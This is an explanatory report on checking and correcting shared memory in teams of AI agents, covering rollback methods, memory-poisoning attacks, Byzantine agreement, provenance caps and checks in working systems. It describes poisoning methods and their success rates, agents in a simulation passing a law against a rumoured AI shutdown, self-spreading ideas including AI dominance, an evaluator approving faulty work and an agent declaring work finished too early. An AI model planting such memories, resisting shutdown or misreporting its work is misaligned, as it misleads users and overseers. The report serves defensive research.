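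In the hardest test, the store had 64 current entries and each fault affected 16 of them. MemTxn restored the correct state in all 272 runs. A method that undid a single entry failed in all 136 runs where the update was incomplete or the store no longer matched its event log. Cui and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and started the recovery each time, so the test doesn't show whether a system would detect a fault. A detector for broken records would miss A's date, because that entry is well formed. The researchers don't claim that recovery works when faults repeat or happen at the same time.

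### When restoring is better than selective repair

Restoring works best when the error is recent and nobody knows how far it has spread. Selective repair works best when the error is old and the links are good. Let *n* be the number of entries written since the error, *m* the number that depend on it, and *q* the share of those dependents that the recorded links reach. Restoring discards *n* − *m* good entries, while selective repair leaves *m*(1 − *q*) unsupported ones. If redoing a good entry costs *w* and leaving an unsupported one costs *h*, restoring is better when

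*m*(1 − *q*)*h* > (*n* − *m*)*w*.

Suppose 12 entries depend on the wrong date and the links reach nine of them, so selective repair misses three. If agents have written 300 entries since the error, restoring the memory to its state before the error also discards 288 good ones. That is worthwhile only if leaving an unsupported entry in place is more than 96 times as bad as having to redo a good one. If agents have written only 20 entries, the threshold is about 2.7 times. This comparison leaves out good entries that selective repair removes by mistake.

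Restoring a snapshot can also bring back errors that agents have since fixed. If D corrected the supplier's bank details last week, a snapshot from last month contains the old ones. De Kleer's related objection to snapshots was that what a problem solver learns after one doesn't easily carry over to another. A clean memory also doesn't help if the plan or the instructions were at fault, as they were in most of the failed runs described earlier.

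A team can also withdraw more entries than necessary and then recheck them. In the library-publishing tests, withdrawing every remembered result after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. That is a modest amount of extra work when each check takes little effort, but it would be much more if each withdrawn entry represented a day's work.

Rebuilding the whole store without the false source would also cause many changes unrelated to that source, because a language model won't build the same store twice. Choudhary built one twice from identical documents, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers produced a difference of only 6,248 items.

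Rebuilding only the affected entries is safer. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a method that first withdraws everything affected, then prepares replacements and republishes only those that pass validation. C would briefly have no spring plan, which is better than reading an old plan next to a corrected date.

### Missing links and actions that can't be undone

Selective repair misses a conclusion if nobody recorded its link to the false entry. If C copies "ends 31 March" into a new note without naming A's entry, the note remains after that entry is withdrawn. C may also still have the date in its current context, which a change to the store doesn't affect. Treating everything written after the error as suspect would catch the note, but it would also raise many false alarms. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) explicitly rejects this approach and requires a recorded dependency.

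A harness can reduce the number of missing links by recording which entries it loaded into an agent's context before each write. The resulting list will be too long, because it will include entries that the agent loaded but didn't use. It is still useful for finding decisions to review. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) treats a path from a changed fact to a decision as a reason to review the decision, not proof that it is wrong.

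Changing memory can't undo an action outside the system. Cancelling C's order is a new action that the supplier may refuse, and a second email can correct the first but can't make anyone forget it. MemTX only logs that an action needs undoing and leaves someone else to undo it. It also classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, although a refund may be reversible only until the payment settles.

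That is another reason to keep withdrawn entries in the store, linked to the actions that relied on them. Anyone who discovers the amendment can then find the order, the supplier and everyone who received the wrong summary. C should check for amendments itself before any order that can't be cancelled, because a committed entry may still be false.

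## Do these checks hold when someone plants false memories?

Most of these checks work less well against planted memories, because an attacker can tailor a falsehood to the check. Checks for agreement or consistency are the easiest to satisfy. Limiting how agents may use a memory based on its type of source is more promising, as long as the attacker can't fake the source.

### How a planted memory differs from a mistake

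Agent A was careless when it recorded that the supplier's contract ends on 31 March. A competitor who wanted the company to buy elsewhere could plant the same date on purpose, which is called memory poisoning. The competitor would state the date without hedging, because agents act more readily on unhedged claims. They might plant it while the memory store is new and holds little that contradicts it, and they would make it appear to come from the kind of source the team trusts most.

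A verifier's measured error rates are a poor guide to how it handles an attack, because they are averages over mistakes that nobody chose to fool it, and because an attacker can keep trying. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong claims and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer than 50.

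### Poisoning through ordinary use

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, planted entries directly in an agent's memory. *MNEMA* (Smith) reports that it succeeded more than 80% of the time with only 0.1% of the memory poisoned. Later attacks needed no direct access. *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes MINJA, which corrupted an agent's memory just by sending it queries. Another attack, MemoryGraft, used harmless-looking documents, and Smith reports that agents then recalled poisoned entries 50% of the time.

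Agents seem to resist bad instructions better than bad memories. In a live trial by Bau Lab (2026), one agent refused more than 14 versions of an injected instruction. Princeton's AI blog describes CrAIBench, a 2025 benchmark with more than 500 attacks on agents that handle tasks such as cryptocurrency trades. Basic defences stopped most simple injections, but even the strongest models followed planted memories more than half the time. This is probably because an injected instruction visibly comes from outside, while a planted memory looks like something the agent already knows.

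*Is it my preference?* (2026) tested memories planted through social interaction. On average across several memory systems and models, the attack steered the agent's choice of tool in 92% of cases and leaked private data in 70%. An older method, which disguises the attacker's text as a trusted document or user instruction, succeeded in 69% and 48% of cases, respectively. A rule that lets only the user authorize actions gives no protection if the memory store records an outsider's suggestion as the user's own preference.

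### The address that came back after 46 hours

An agent can recognise an attack and still store what the attacker planted. In Emergence World 2, the startup Emergence AI ran eight simulated towns of ten agents each (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth mixed several. Most ran for 16 days, while the researchers sent malicious links, spread a false memo and exposed agents' private memories.

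Grok's town ran out of energy on the fourth day. In the other seven towns, Inc. Russia reports, agents recognised the malicious links and warned one another. Some kept using the content anyway, and a few saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried a malicious address again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* notes that a check made straight after the attack could have made the problem look solved.

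According to the false memo, humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In all seven towns, agents acted on the memo before checking it. The Gemini town passed a law in response within 78 minutes. Some DeepSeek agents checked the story and published a denial after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but it kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to deny it publicly. With only one town per model, these differences between models could be chance.

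Tests of memory poisoning therefore need to continue into later sessions. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes such a test. An agent reads posts in the background on a copy of a social network, talks with its user as usual, and receives an ordinary request to save its memory. The researchers then check whether the posts influence the agent in a new session.

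### Ideas that spread between agents

A planted memory is more dangerous if it also leads agents to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Mind Viruses* (2026) with teams of six coding agents that shared files and could message one another. One agent started with an idea and a drive to spread it, and could only send messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI over humans. Another model had rewritten the starting instructions over several generations to make them spread better.

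After 30 turns, a judge scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the idea. The AI-dominance idea spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. Ideas seldom spread far when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them on.

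A short warning about self-propagating ideas made agents almost immune to them, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. This is encouraging for defending against ideologies, which are conspicuous in a coding project. It may not apply to a false contract date, which looks like ordinary work and spreads because other agents need the date.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a team in which an attacker controlled one agent. They tried two general safety instructions and two "vaccines", which were false memories of having handled malicious input safely. These defences reduced the spread of harmful instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

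Shared files can carry an attack between assistants that belong to different people. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) ran 12 large simulations, each starting with 30 assistants and three infected files. Every run ended before its limit of 60 time steps because the attack had either infected every assistant or could no longer reach the rest. In each run, at most 148 of the 870 possible writer–reader pairs ever shared a file, so the attack didn't need a densely connected group. The researchers treat these runs as descriptive because each model had only one run per simulated world.

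### What agreement can guarantee

Computer scientists studied groups with lying members long before language models. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when up to *f* of them may be faulty in any way, including by lying. A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two.

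To see why three members can't tolerate one liar, suppose A tells B and C when the contract ends, and B and C then tell each other what they heard. B heard 31 March, but C says it heard 30 June. Either A gave them different dates or C is lying, and B can't tell which.

A fourth member, D, solves the problem. If C is the liar, B and D both heard 31 March from A and outvote C. If A is the liar, then B, C and D are honest and exchange what they heard, so they all have the same three reports and can reach the same decision by applying the same rule.

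A second argument gives the general bound when messages can be delayed. Up to *f* of a group's *n* members may never answer, so the group has to decide after *n* − *f* replies. The missing members may be honest but slow, so up to *f* of the replies may still be lies. That leaves at least *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which must outnumber the lies, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

Both arguments assume that the group never has more than *f* faulty members, that the others follow the rules exactly, and that everyone knows who sent each message. If messages arrive on time, signatures reduce the number of members needed, because they stop C from misreporting what A said. If delays are unpredictable, the group needs 3*f* + 1 members even with signatures.

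These assumptions fit language models poorly. Smith points out that classical methods require a check to give the same result every time, but a model's judgement may vary. Meng and colleagues reject the assumption that the remaining members are honest. An attacker doesn't need to control many agents, because one planted document can mislead every agent that reads it. A group of ten agents can tolerate three liars, but this tolerance doesn't protect the group if all ten trust the same forged amendment.

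Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that honest members agree and that they adopt the sender's value if the sender is honest. If A honestly reports 31 March from the old contract, everyone will adopt the wrong date even if the protocol works perfectly. A team with one shared store has less need of this guarantee, because every agent already reads the same entry, but it still needs to know whether the entry is true.

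### Comparing a new entry with the rest of the store

A-MemGuard looks for memories that lead to unusual conclusions. It retrieves several related memories, works out the reasoning each one supports, and compares the results. If an attacker plants advice to pay a supplier in advance, but memories of earlier orders all support paying on delivery, the planted advice stands out.

This check works only if the store already holds enough honest memories on the subject. An attacker can defeat it by planting several entries that support one another, or by choosing a subject that the store doesn't cover. The check can also reject a true memory, such as B's correct date of 30 June when three agents have repeated 31 March. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark showed that a supporting document is often enough for a false claim to pass the check.

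EquiMem, the system that Meng and colleagues propose for agents that debate, tries to avoid relying on any agent's opinion. Its main version works on a memory that stores the meaning of each entry as a list of numbers:

1. One agent proposes an entry. The other agents act as auditors, but they don't vote on it.
2. Software counts how many existing entries are close to the new one in meaning. An unusually high count lowers the score, because such an entry would turn up in many searches.
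3. The software picks one of each auditor's pending searches at random and runs it with and without the new entry. The more the results change, the lower the score. Auditors with a better record count for more.
4. If the combined score is at least the median for recently admitted entries, the entry goes in. Its score then determines how much weight it has in later searches.

A second version, for memories stored as a network of facts, checks whether new links fit the existing ones. Neither version calls a language model to decide.

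EquiMem outperformed the other safeguards in every combination of benchmark, debate method and memory that Meng and colleagues tested. Its performance stayed close to normal even when half of the agents were hostile. This doesn't contradict the one-third limit, because EquiMem doesn't need the agents to agree.

But EquiMem's score measures how much an entry disturbs the store, and a false entry may disturb it very little. The entries for 31 March and 30 June would probably get similar scores, since they differ only in the date. An attacker who wants to mislead C about one order doesn't need to influence many searches. EquiMem could also penalise an important correction, because such a correction should change what agents find.

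Unless something else resets the threshold, it will also tend to become stricter over time, whether or not the claims are getting worse. Every admitted entry scores at or above the current median, so new entries can raise the median but never lower it.

### Capping belief by source

A provenance cap limits how strongly agents may believe an entry, based on where it came from. It is meant to stop an attacker from making weak evidence count as strong by repeating it.

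Suppose claims on ordinary web pages are right 60% of the time, and five pages say that the contract ends on 31 March. If agents start at even odds and treat the pages as independent, the odds become (0.6 / 0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If all five pages copy one false claim, that confidence is unjustified. Capping confidence from web pages at 60% keeps it there no matter how many pages repeat the claim. The team could let C look for other suppliers at 60% confidence but require 90% before C places an order it can't cancel.

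A claim has to keep its cap when agents rewrite it. Otherwise, C could summarize a web page and the store would give the summary the higher cap of an agent's report. The simplest rule gives each new entry the lowest cap among the sources it relies on. Under this rule, if a summary combines a date from a signed amendment with a fact from a web page, the date also gets the web page's cap, so it is better to store the two facts separately.

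Caps also limit belief in true claims. Even if five people independently report the same fact online, belief can't rise above 60%, so the team needs a better source or a person's decision. Attackers also benefit from faking a source with a higher cap. A false authoritative label usually defeated the source-type rule for admitting claims, and it would also defeat a cap based on the same label. The harness should therefore set the cap by how an entry arrived, such as through the company's contract system, and never by what is written in the entry about its source.

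### MNEMA: memories that can dissent or abstain

MNEMA, Smith's proposed design, turns each memory into an active "witness". Each witness holds a claim, references to the claim's evidence, a cryptographic identity, and a journal that only grows. Witnesses can support or contradict one another's claims, or decline to speak.

When the system must decide something, relevant witnesses answer or decline to, and software combines their answers into a proposed action. Three critics from different model families score the proposal, and a separate group can veto it on security or compliance grounds. A fixed formula then determines whether the system acts, escalates, waits or drops the proposal.

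MNEMA gives each witness one reputation for when it speaks and another for when it stays silent, and trusts it only as much as the lower of the two. A witness therefore loses trust if it always speaks on weak evidence or if it stays silent when it has something relevant to contribute. A retired witness remains in the store and redirects searches to its successor, so agents can still trace why a claim disappeared.

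Smith proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody without a witness's secret key can change an old journal entry unnoticed. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The proof doesn't cover stolen keys or false statements. If agent A wrongly records that "the contract ends on 31 March", A's signature shows only that A's key signed the entry.

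To catch false claims, MNEMA spreads an important claim over several related witnesses that should differ in model family, original source and route into the store. A search compares the main witness with some of the others, and any disagreement reveals a problem. The check misses the problem only if an attacker has corrupted all of them. Let *α* be the probability that a shared cause corrupts every witness at once, and *β* the probability that a witness is corrupt for its own reasons. With *n* witnesses, the probability that all are corrupt is

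*α* + (1 − *α*)*β*ⁿ.

Adding witnesses shrinks the second term but does not change *α*. In Smith's example, the system compares five witnesses, each with a 10% chance of corruption. The table extends this example with calculations of the share of corrupted main witnesses that would pass and how often a sound one would meet disagreement. The last row uses the average correlation between the errors of Kohli's nine judges, which is only a rough guide to how an attack would spread.

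| Correlation between witnesses | All five corrupt | Corrupted main witnesses that pass | Sound main witnesses that meet disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 34% |
| 0.1 (Smith's example) | 1.1% | 11% | 31% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's judges) | 4.2% | 42% | 22% |

Smith's detection rate of almost 99% for the middle row includes all the cases in which nothing was corrupt. Among claims whose main witness is corrupt, the check catches 89%. It also flags nearly a third of sound claims, because one corrupted witness is enough to cause a disagreement, which doesn't show which side is right.

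Smith also underestimates how many witnesses a team needs. With *α* at 0.5% and *β* at 9%, Smith states that two witnesses are enough to keep undetected corruption below 1%, but the formula gives 1.3% for two witnesses and 0.6% for three.

These results apply to a mathematical model, and Smith had not tested the defence on a working system when the paper appeared. The planned experiment would run MemoryGraft against an ordinary memory system and a reduced version of MNEMA, with 1, 10 and 100 planted entries. Smith predicts that the rate at which agents recall poisoned entries will fall from about 50% to below 5%. The prediction fails if the rate exceeds 20% with one planted entry or 40% with 100, or if the reduction is less than 30 percentage points. The reduced version covers the witnesses' identities, the screening of new entries and the comparison between related witnesses, so even a successful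 result would leave the rules for abstaining and for making decisions untested.

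## How do working systems combine checking, correction and memory?

Working systems usually let agents write to memory freely and check the entries later, either when an agent is about to use one or between sessions. Finished work more often goes to a separate agent that can judge but not change it. Builders have measured gains from whole systems, but seldom how much the checks contribute.

The table compares five systems from four companies, based on the builders' own accounts. For each system, it shows who has the power to judge, to make changes and to decide what goes into memory.

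| System | Who judges | Who changes the work | Who writes memory | What triggers a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, coding agents that share facts about a codebase | The agent about to use a fact | The same agent | Any of the agents | Code that contradicts the fact |
| Meta's memory agent, which assists one working agent | The memory agent, which judges what is relevant | The working agent | Only the memory agent | A fact the working agent seems about to ignore |
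| Anthropic's app-building team | An evaluator | A generator | No lasting memory, only files for the current job | A score below a set threshold |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for customers | A grader | The working agent | The agents, and a process that revises memory between sessions | An unmet criterion, or a faulty note |
| Cursor's swarm of coding agents | Several reviewers | Workers and a merging agent | Any agent | A review, a conflict between edits or a failed build |

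### Checking a memory just before using it

Copilot's agents write and review code and share what they learn about each codebase. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) gives the example of a review agent that sees a developer update the same version number in three files at once. The agent saves the rule that the three numbers must match, the file and line of each number, and the reason for remembering the rule.

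Each new session starts with the most recent memories in the agent's prompt. Before using one, the agent is supposed to open the cited lines. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the code supports it, the agent can save it again with a new date. GitHub considered a background service that would remove duplicates and resolve conflicts in advance, but decided it would be complex and expensive. Agents would still have had to check each memory before using it, because a fact may be true in one branch of the code and not in another.

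People have some control over the store. According to GitHub's documentation, agents save facts about a codebase only while working for someone with permission to change it, and the codebase's owners can delete any entry. The system deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. Since May 2026, the prompt that asks a user to approve a new memory has also shown whether other contributors will see it, according to a product update (GitHub, 2026). The check on users' personal preferences is weaker because the agent has no code to compare them with and has to use its own judgement.

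The citation check has the same gap as agent B's check in the purchasing example, since an entry that cites the right line of the original contract would pass. GitHub tested the check by planting facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Agents caught and corrected them in every case, though GitHub doesn't say how many there were. The check is best at catching errors like these, so a harder test would plant a false rule that cites real lines that seem to support it.

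In randomized trials GitHub also ran, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments rose from 75% to 77% with memory. Both differences are far too large to be chance, and they come from everyday use, so this is the strongest evidence here that shared memory is useful. But the trials compared memory with no memory, so they didn't measure what the citation check added. Developers can also merge code that later turns out to be wrong.

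### A separate agent that decides when to remind

An agent can still have a fact in its context and fail to act on it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, describe a remedy developed at Meta, in which a second agent maintains the memory and interrupts when a fact seems to matter. In their experiments it ran at every step:

1. It reads the task, the last eight messages and its own memory bank.
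2. It edits the bank. It can save a fact, save an attempt and its result, delete an entry, or update private notes on progress.
3. It writes a short reminder for the working agent's next step, or stays silent.

The working agent never edits the bank and normally sees only the reminders. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary member. Without the memory agent, the working agent believed the customer and paid compensation. With it, the working agent received a reminder to rely on the records.

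With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39 of 85 command-line tasks instead of 32. When Opus was also the working agent, it completed 39 instead of 37. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, Sonnet's success rate rose from 55.0% to 61.8% and Opus's from 66.2% to 68.7%.

Wu and colleagues then varied what Sonnet received on τ²-bench. The counts below follow from the published success rates.

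| What the working agent received | Tasks completed, out of 278 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 153 |
| Reminders when the memory agent chose to give them | 170 |
| A reminder at every step | 171 |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 163 |
| Reminders from an agent with no memory bank | 169 |
| Entries retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory product | 169 |

The choice to stay silent made almost no difference to the total. Wu and colleagues favour it because it scores higher, 64.3% to 63.5%, when the three types of task count equally. That lead comes from three airline tasks, and each task ran only once.

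The memory bank made little difference either, since an adviser without one did nearly as well. Much of Sonnet's improvement may therefore have come from having a stronger model watch its work. The gains were smaller when Opus assisted Opus, which fits this explanation. The memory agent also caused some errors, for instance by presenting a guess too confidently.

### Watching for stuck workers

The Witnesses in Steve Yegge's Gas Town also watch other agents at work, looking for any that are stuck and nudging them to continue.

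This work is useful, but it isn't verification. In the purchasing example, a Witness could restart agent A if it stalled halfway through the contract, but would have no reason to intervene if A finished promptly and recorded the wrong date. A team with Witnesses therefore still needs a verifier. A nudge could also make matters worse if an agent had paused because it lacked evidence.

### An evaluator that can't change the work

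In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic describes a team of three agents that builds software over several hours. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it. In the first version, they worked through one feature at a time:

1. The generator proposed what it would build and how to test it.
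2. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed what "done" would mean.
3. The generator wrote the code.
4. The evaluator used the running program as a customer would, clicking through pages and checking the database.
5. If any score fell below its threshold, the evaluator sent the work back with a list of faults.

The criteria could be detailed, with 27 for a single stage of one project.

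At first, the evaluator found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer who built the system read the evaluator's logs, found verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is easier than making a generator criticize its own work.

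The evidence for the whole design is mostly one engineer's impressions. When asked to build a tool for making video games, a single agent produced one whose games didn't respond to input. The three-agent team produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because it used only one run of each and the planner had also given the team a much more ambitious specification.

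When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the feature-by-feature stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished a complete build. The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could do reliably, but it still helped with harder work. In a music program built with the new version, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture sound.

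Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a simpler form of the same separation in a service for customers. The customer writes the criteria for success, and a grader checks the result against them in its own context, so the working agent's reasoning can't influence the grader. If the work falls short, the agent tries again, up to three times by default and 20 at most, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*.

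In its own tests, Anthropic found that this raised success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop. That is the best case, and the announcement doesn't include the number of tasks or how often the grader passed bad work. The independent error rates reported earlier for other verifiers are a reason to measure the grader's errors separately.

### Correcting memory between sessions

Managed Agents can also revise their memory through a scheduled process that Anthropic calls dreaming. It reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store, leaving out duplicates and outdated entries. The original stays intact, so customers can go back to it. They can let the new version take effect automatically or review the changes first.

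Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents dreaming as a way to correct mistakes as well as organize notes. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese account of that article, gives an example from the game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap because it trusted the note. The dreaming process compared the note with the original session log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. Claude then got through that part of the game.

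The system could make this correction because it had kept the log. The log would also help if agent A had misread the date in the contract. But if no agent had ever opened the amendment, nothing in the logs would contradict 31 March, and dreaming could make the error look better established by copying it into a summary.

The measured benefits of organized notes depend on the task. In one test, Claude Opus 5 answered 25 questions about company documents. It met 53% of the grading criteria with a search tool alone and 61% when it also had a wiki, a set of linked notes made from the documents. These figures come from *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's article. The summary also reports no clear gain on a task where a single document usually held the answer. The test measures whether organized notes help an agent find things. It doesn't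 measure how many false entries dreaming removes or creates.

Customers' results are harder to interpret. Harvey, a legal software company, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, but the announcement doesn't give the completion rate without dreaming.

### Correcting errors without stopping every agent

A single checkpoint can hold up a team of hundreds of agents. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, learned this while building a web browser with a swarm of agents. Planners divided up the work and workers wrote the code. In the version Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor had also tried an "integrator" that controlled quality and merged the workers' code, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

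In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that Cursor later dropped the judge from a simplified version of its system because agents seemed good enough at following instructions to completion. Among other faults, the lead agent in that version declared the work finished too early. Lin blames its having too many jobs, including planning, coding, reviewing and deciding when to stop. The next design separated planning from coding again but didn't bring back the judge.

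Cursor also tried requiring every change to be completely correct before a worker could submit it. One small mistake could then stop the whole swarm, because many agents would abandon their own tasks and get in one another's way trying to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate some errors while agents work and suggests a final clean-up before release. Lin describes the remaining error rate as small and stable but doesn't give a figure.

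The newer system, which Lin presents in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, adds several kinds of correction:

- Cursor tried reviewers that saw different evidence, such as the worker's full record, only its output, or only the codebase. No single view caught everything, so the system combines them.
- When two agents edit the same code, a third agent with no stake in either version merges them.
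- An agent may deliberately break shared code to improve it, leaving a comment that explains why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to build, and the agents that run into those failures read the comment and update their own parts.

The last method uses the compiler to find whatever depends on a change, so nobody has to record the links by hand. This works because the compiler can detect code that no longer fits. C would have no similar program to detect that its spring plan relied on an old contract date.

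The swarm's shared memory has fewer safeguards. Agents write a "Field Guide" for one another, and the only fixed rule is a limit on its length. The system loads the guide's index into every new agent's context, so a false line there would reach every agent that started afterwards. Lin calls the early results promising but doesn't report a separate test of the guide.

Cursor compared the old and new systems by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The agents couldn't see the tests used to score the result. After four hours, the new system passed 73–85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11–77%. Every version of the new system eventually passed all the tests. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts between edits in under two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

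These measured improvements are large, but Cursor changed the planning rules, the version-control software and the reviews all at once. Lin only suspects that the reviewers were a major reason for them.

### What the checks cost

| Check | Extra model work | Delay | People's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's citation check | A few file reads for each memory used | Not significant, according to GitHub | Optional review by owners |
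| Meta's memory agent | Work by a leading model at every step | Not reported | None during a run |
| Anthropic's evaluator | Not reported separately | Part of runs that lasted hours | Several rounds of reading logs and rewriting prompts |
| Managed Agents' grader | A grading pass and perhaps a revision, several times over | Longer for each revision | Writing the criteria |
| Dreaming | Reading up to 100 sessions, at normal prices | None if it runs while agents are idle | Optional review of changes |
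| Cursor's reviewers | Not reported separately | Not reported | Inspection of the code after each test run |

Copilot's check probably takes the least work, because the agent already has the code and opens only the lines it needs. Similar checks in a purchasing team would take more if an agent had to find and read a long contract each time.

Meta's design takes a lot of computation even when the memory agent sends no message, because the agent has to run to decide whether to send one. To reduce this computation, Wu and colleagues tried a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent. Without training, it slightly lowered the working agent's average score on a set of practice tasks compared with having no memory agent. After training, it helped a different working agent complete 35 of 85 command-line tasks, up from 32.

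Published totals can mislead readers about the cost of checking. The 20-fold cost increase at Anthropic covered a planner and a larger program as well as an evaluator. Rebuilding SQLite with Cursor's new system cost between $1,339 and $10,565, but most of the difference came from the choice of models. The workers alone cost $9,373 on GPT-5.5 and $411 on Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 with an Opus 4.8 planner. Lin considers review much cheaper than the work it covers but doesn't give its share of the total cost.

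People's time is the least well measured of the three costs. Anthropic's engineer had to correct the evaluator's judgement before it was useful, and none of the builders reports how many hours such work took. People also spend time stepping in while agents work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. That share has probably fallen, because agents now work for much longer on their own, but a person who steps in less often has more unchecked work to review each time.
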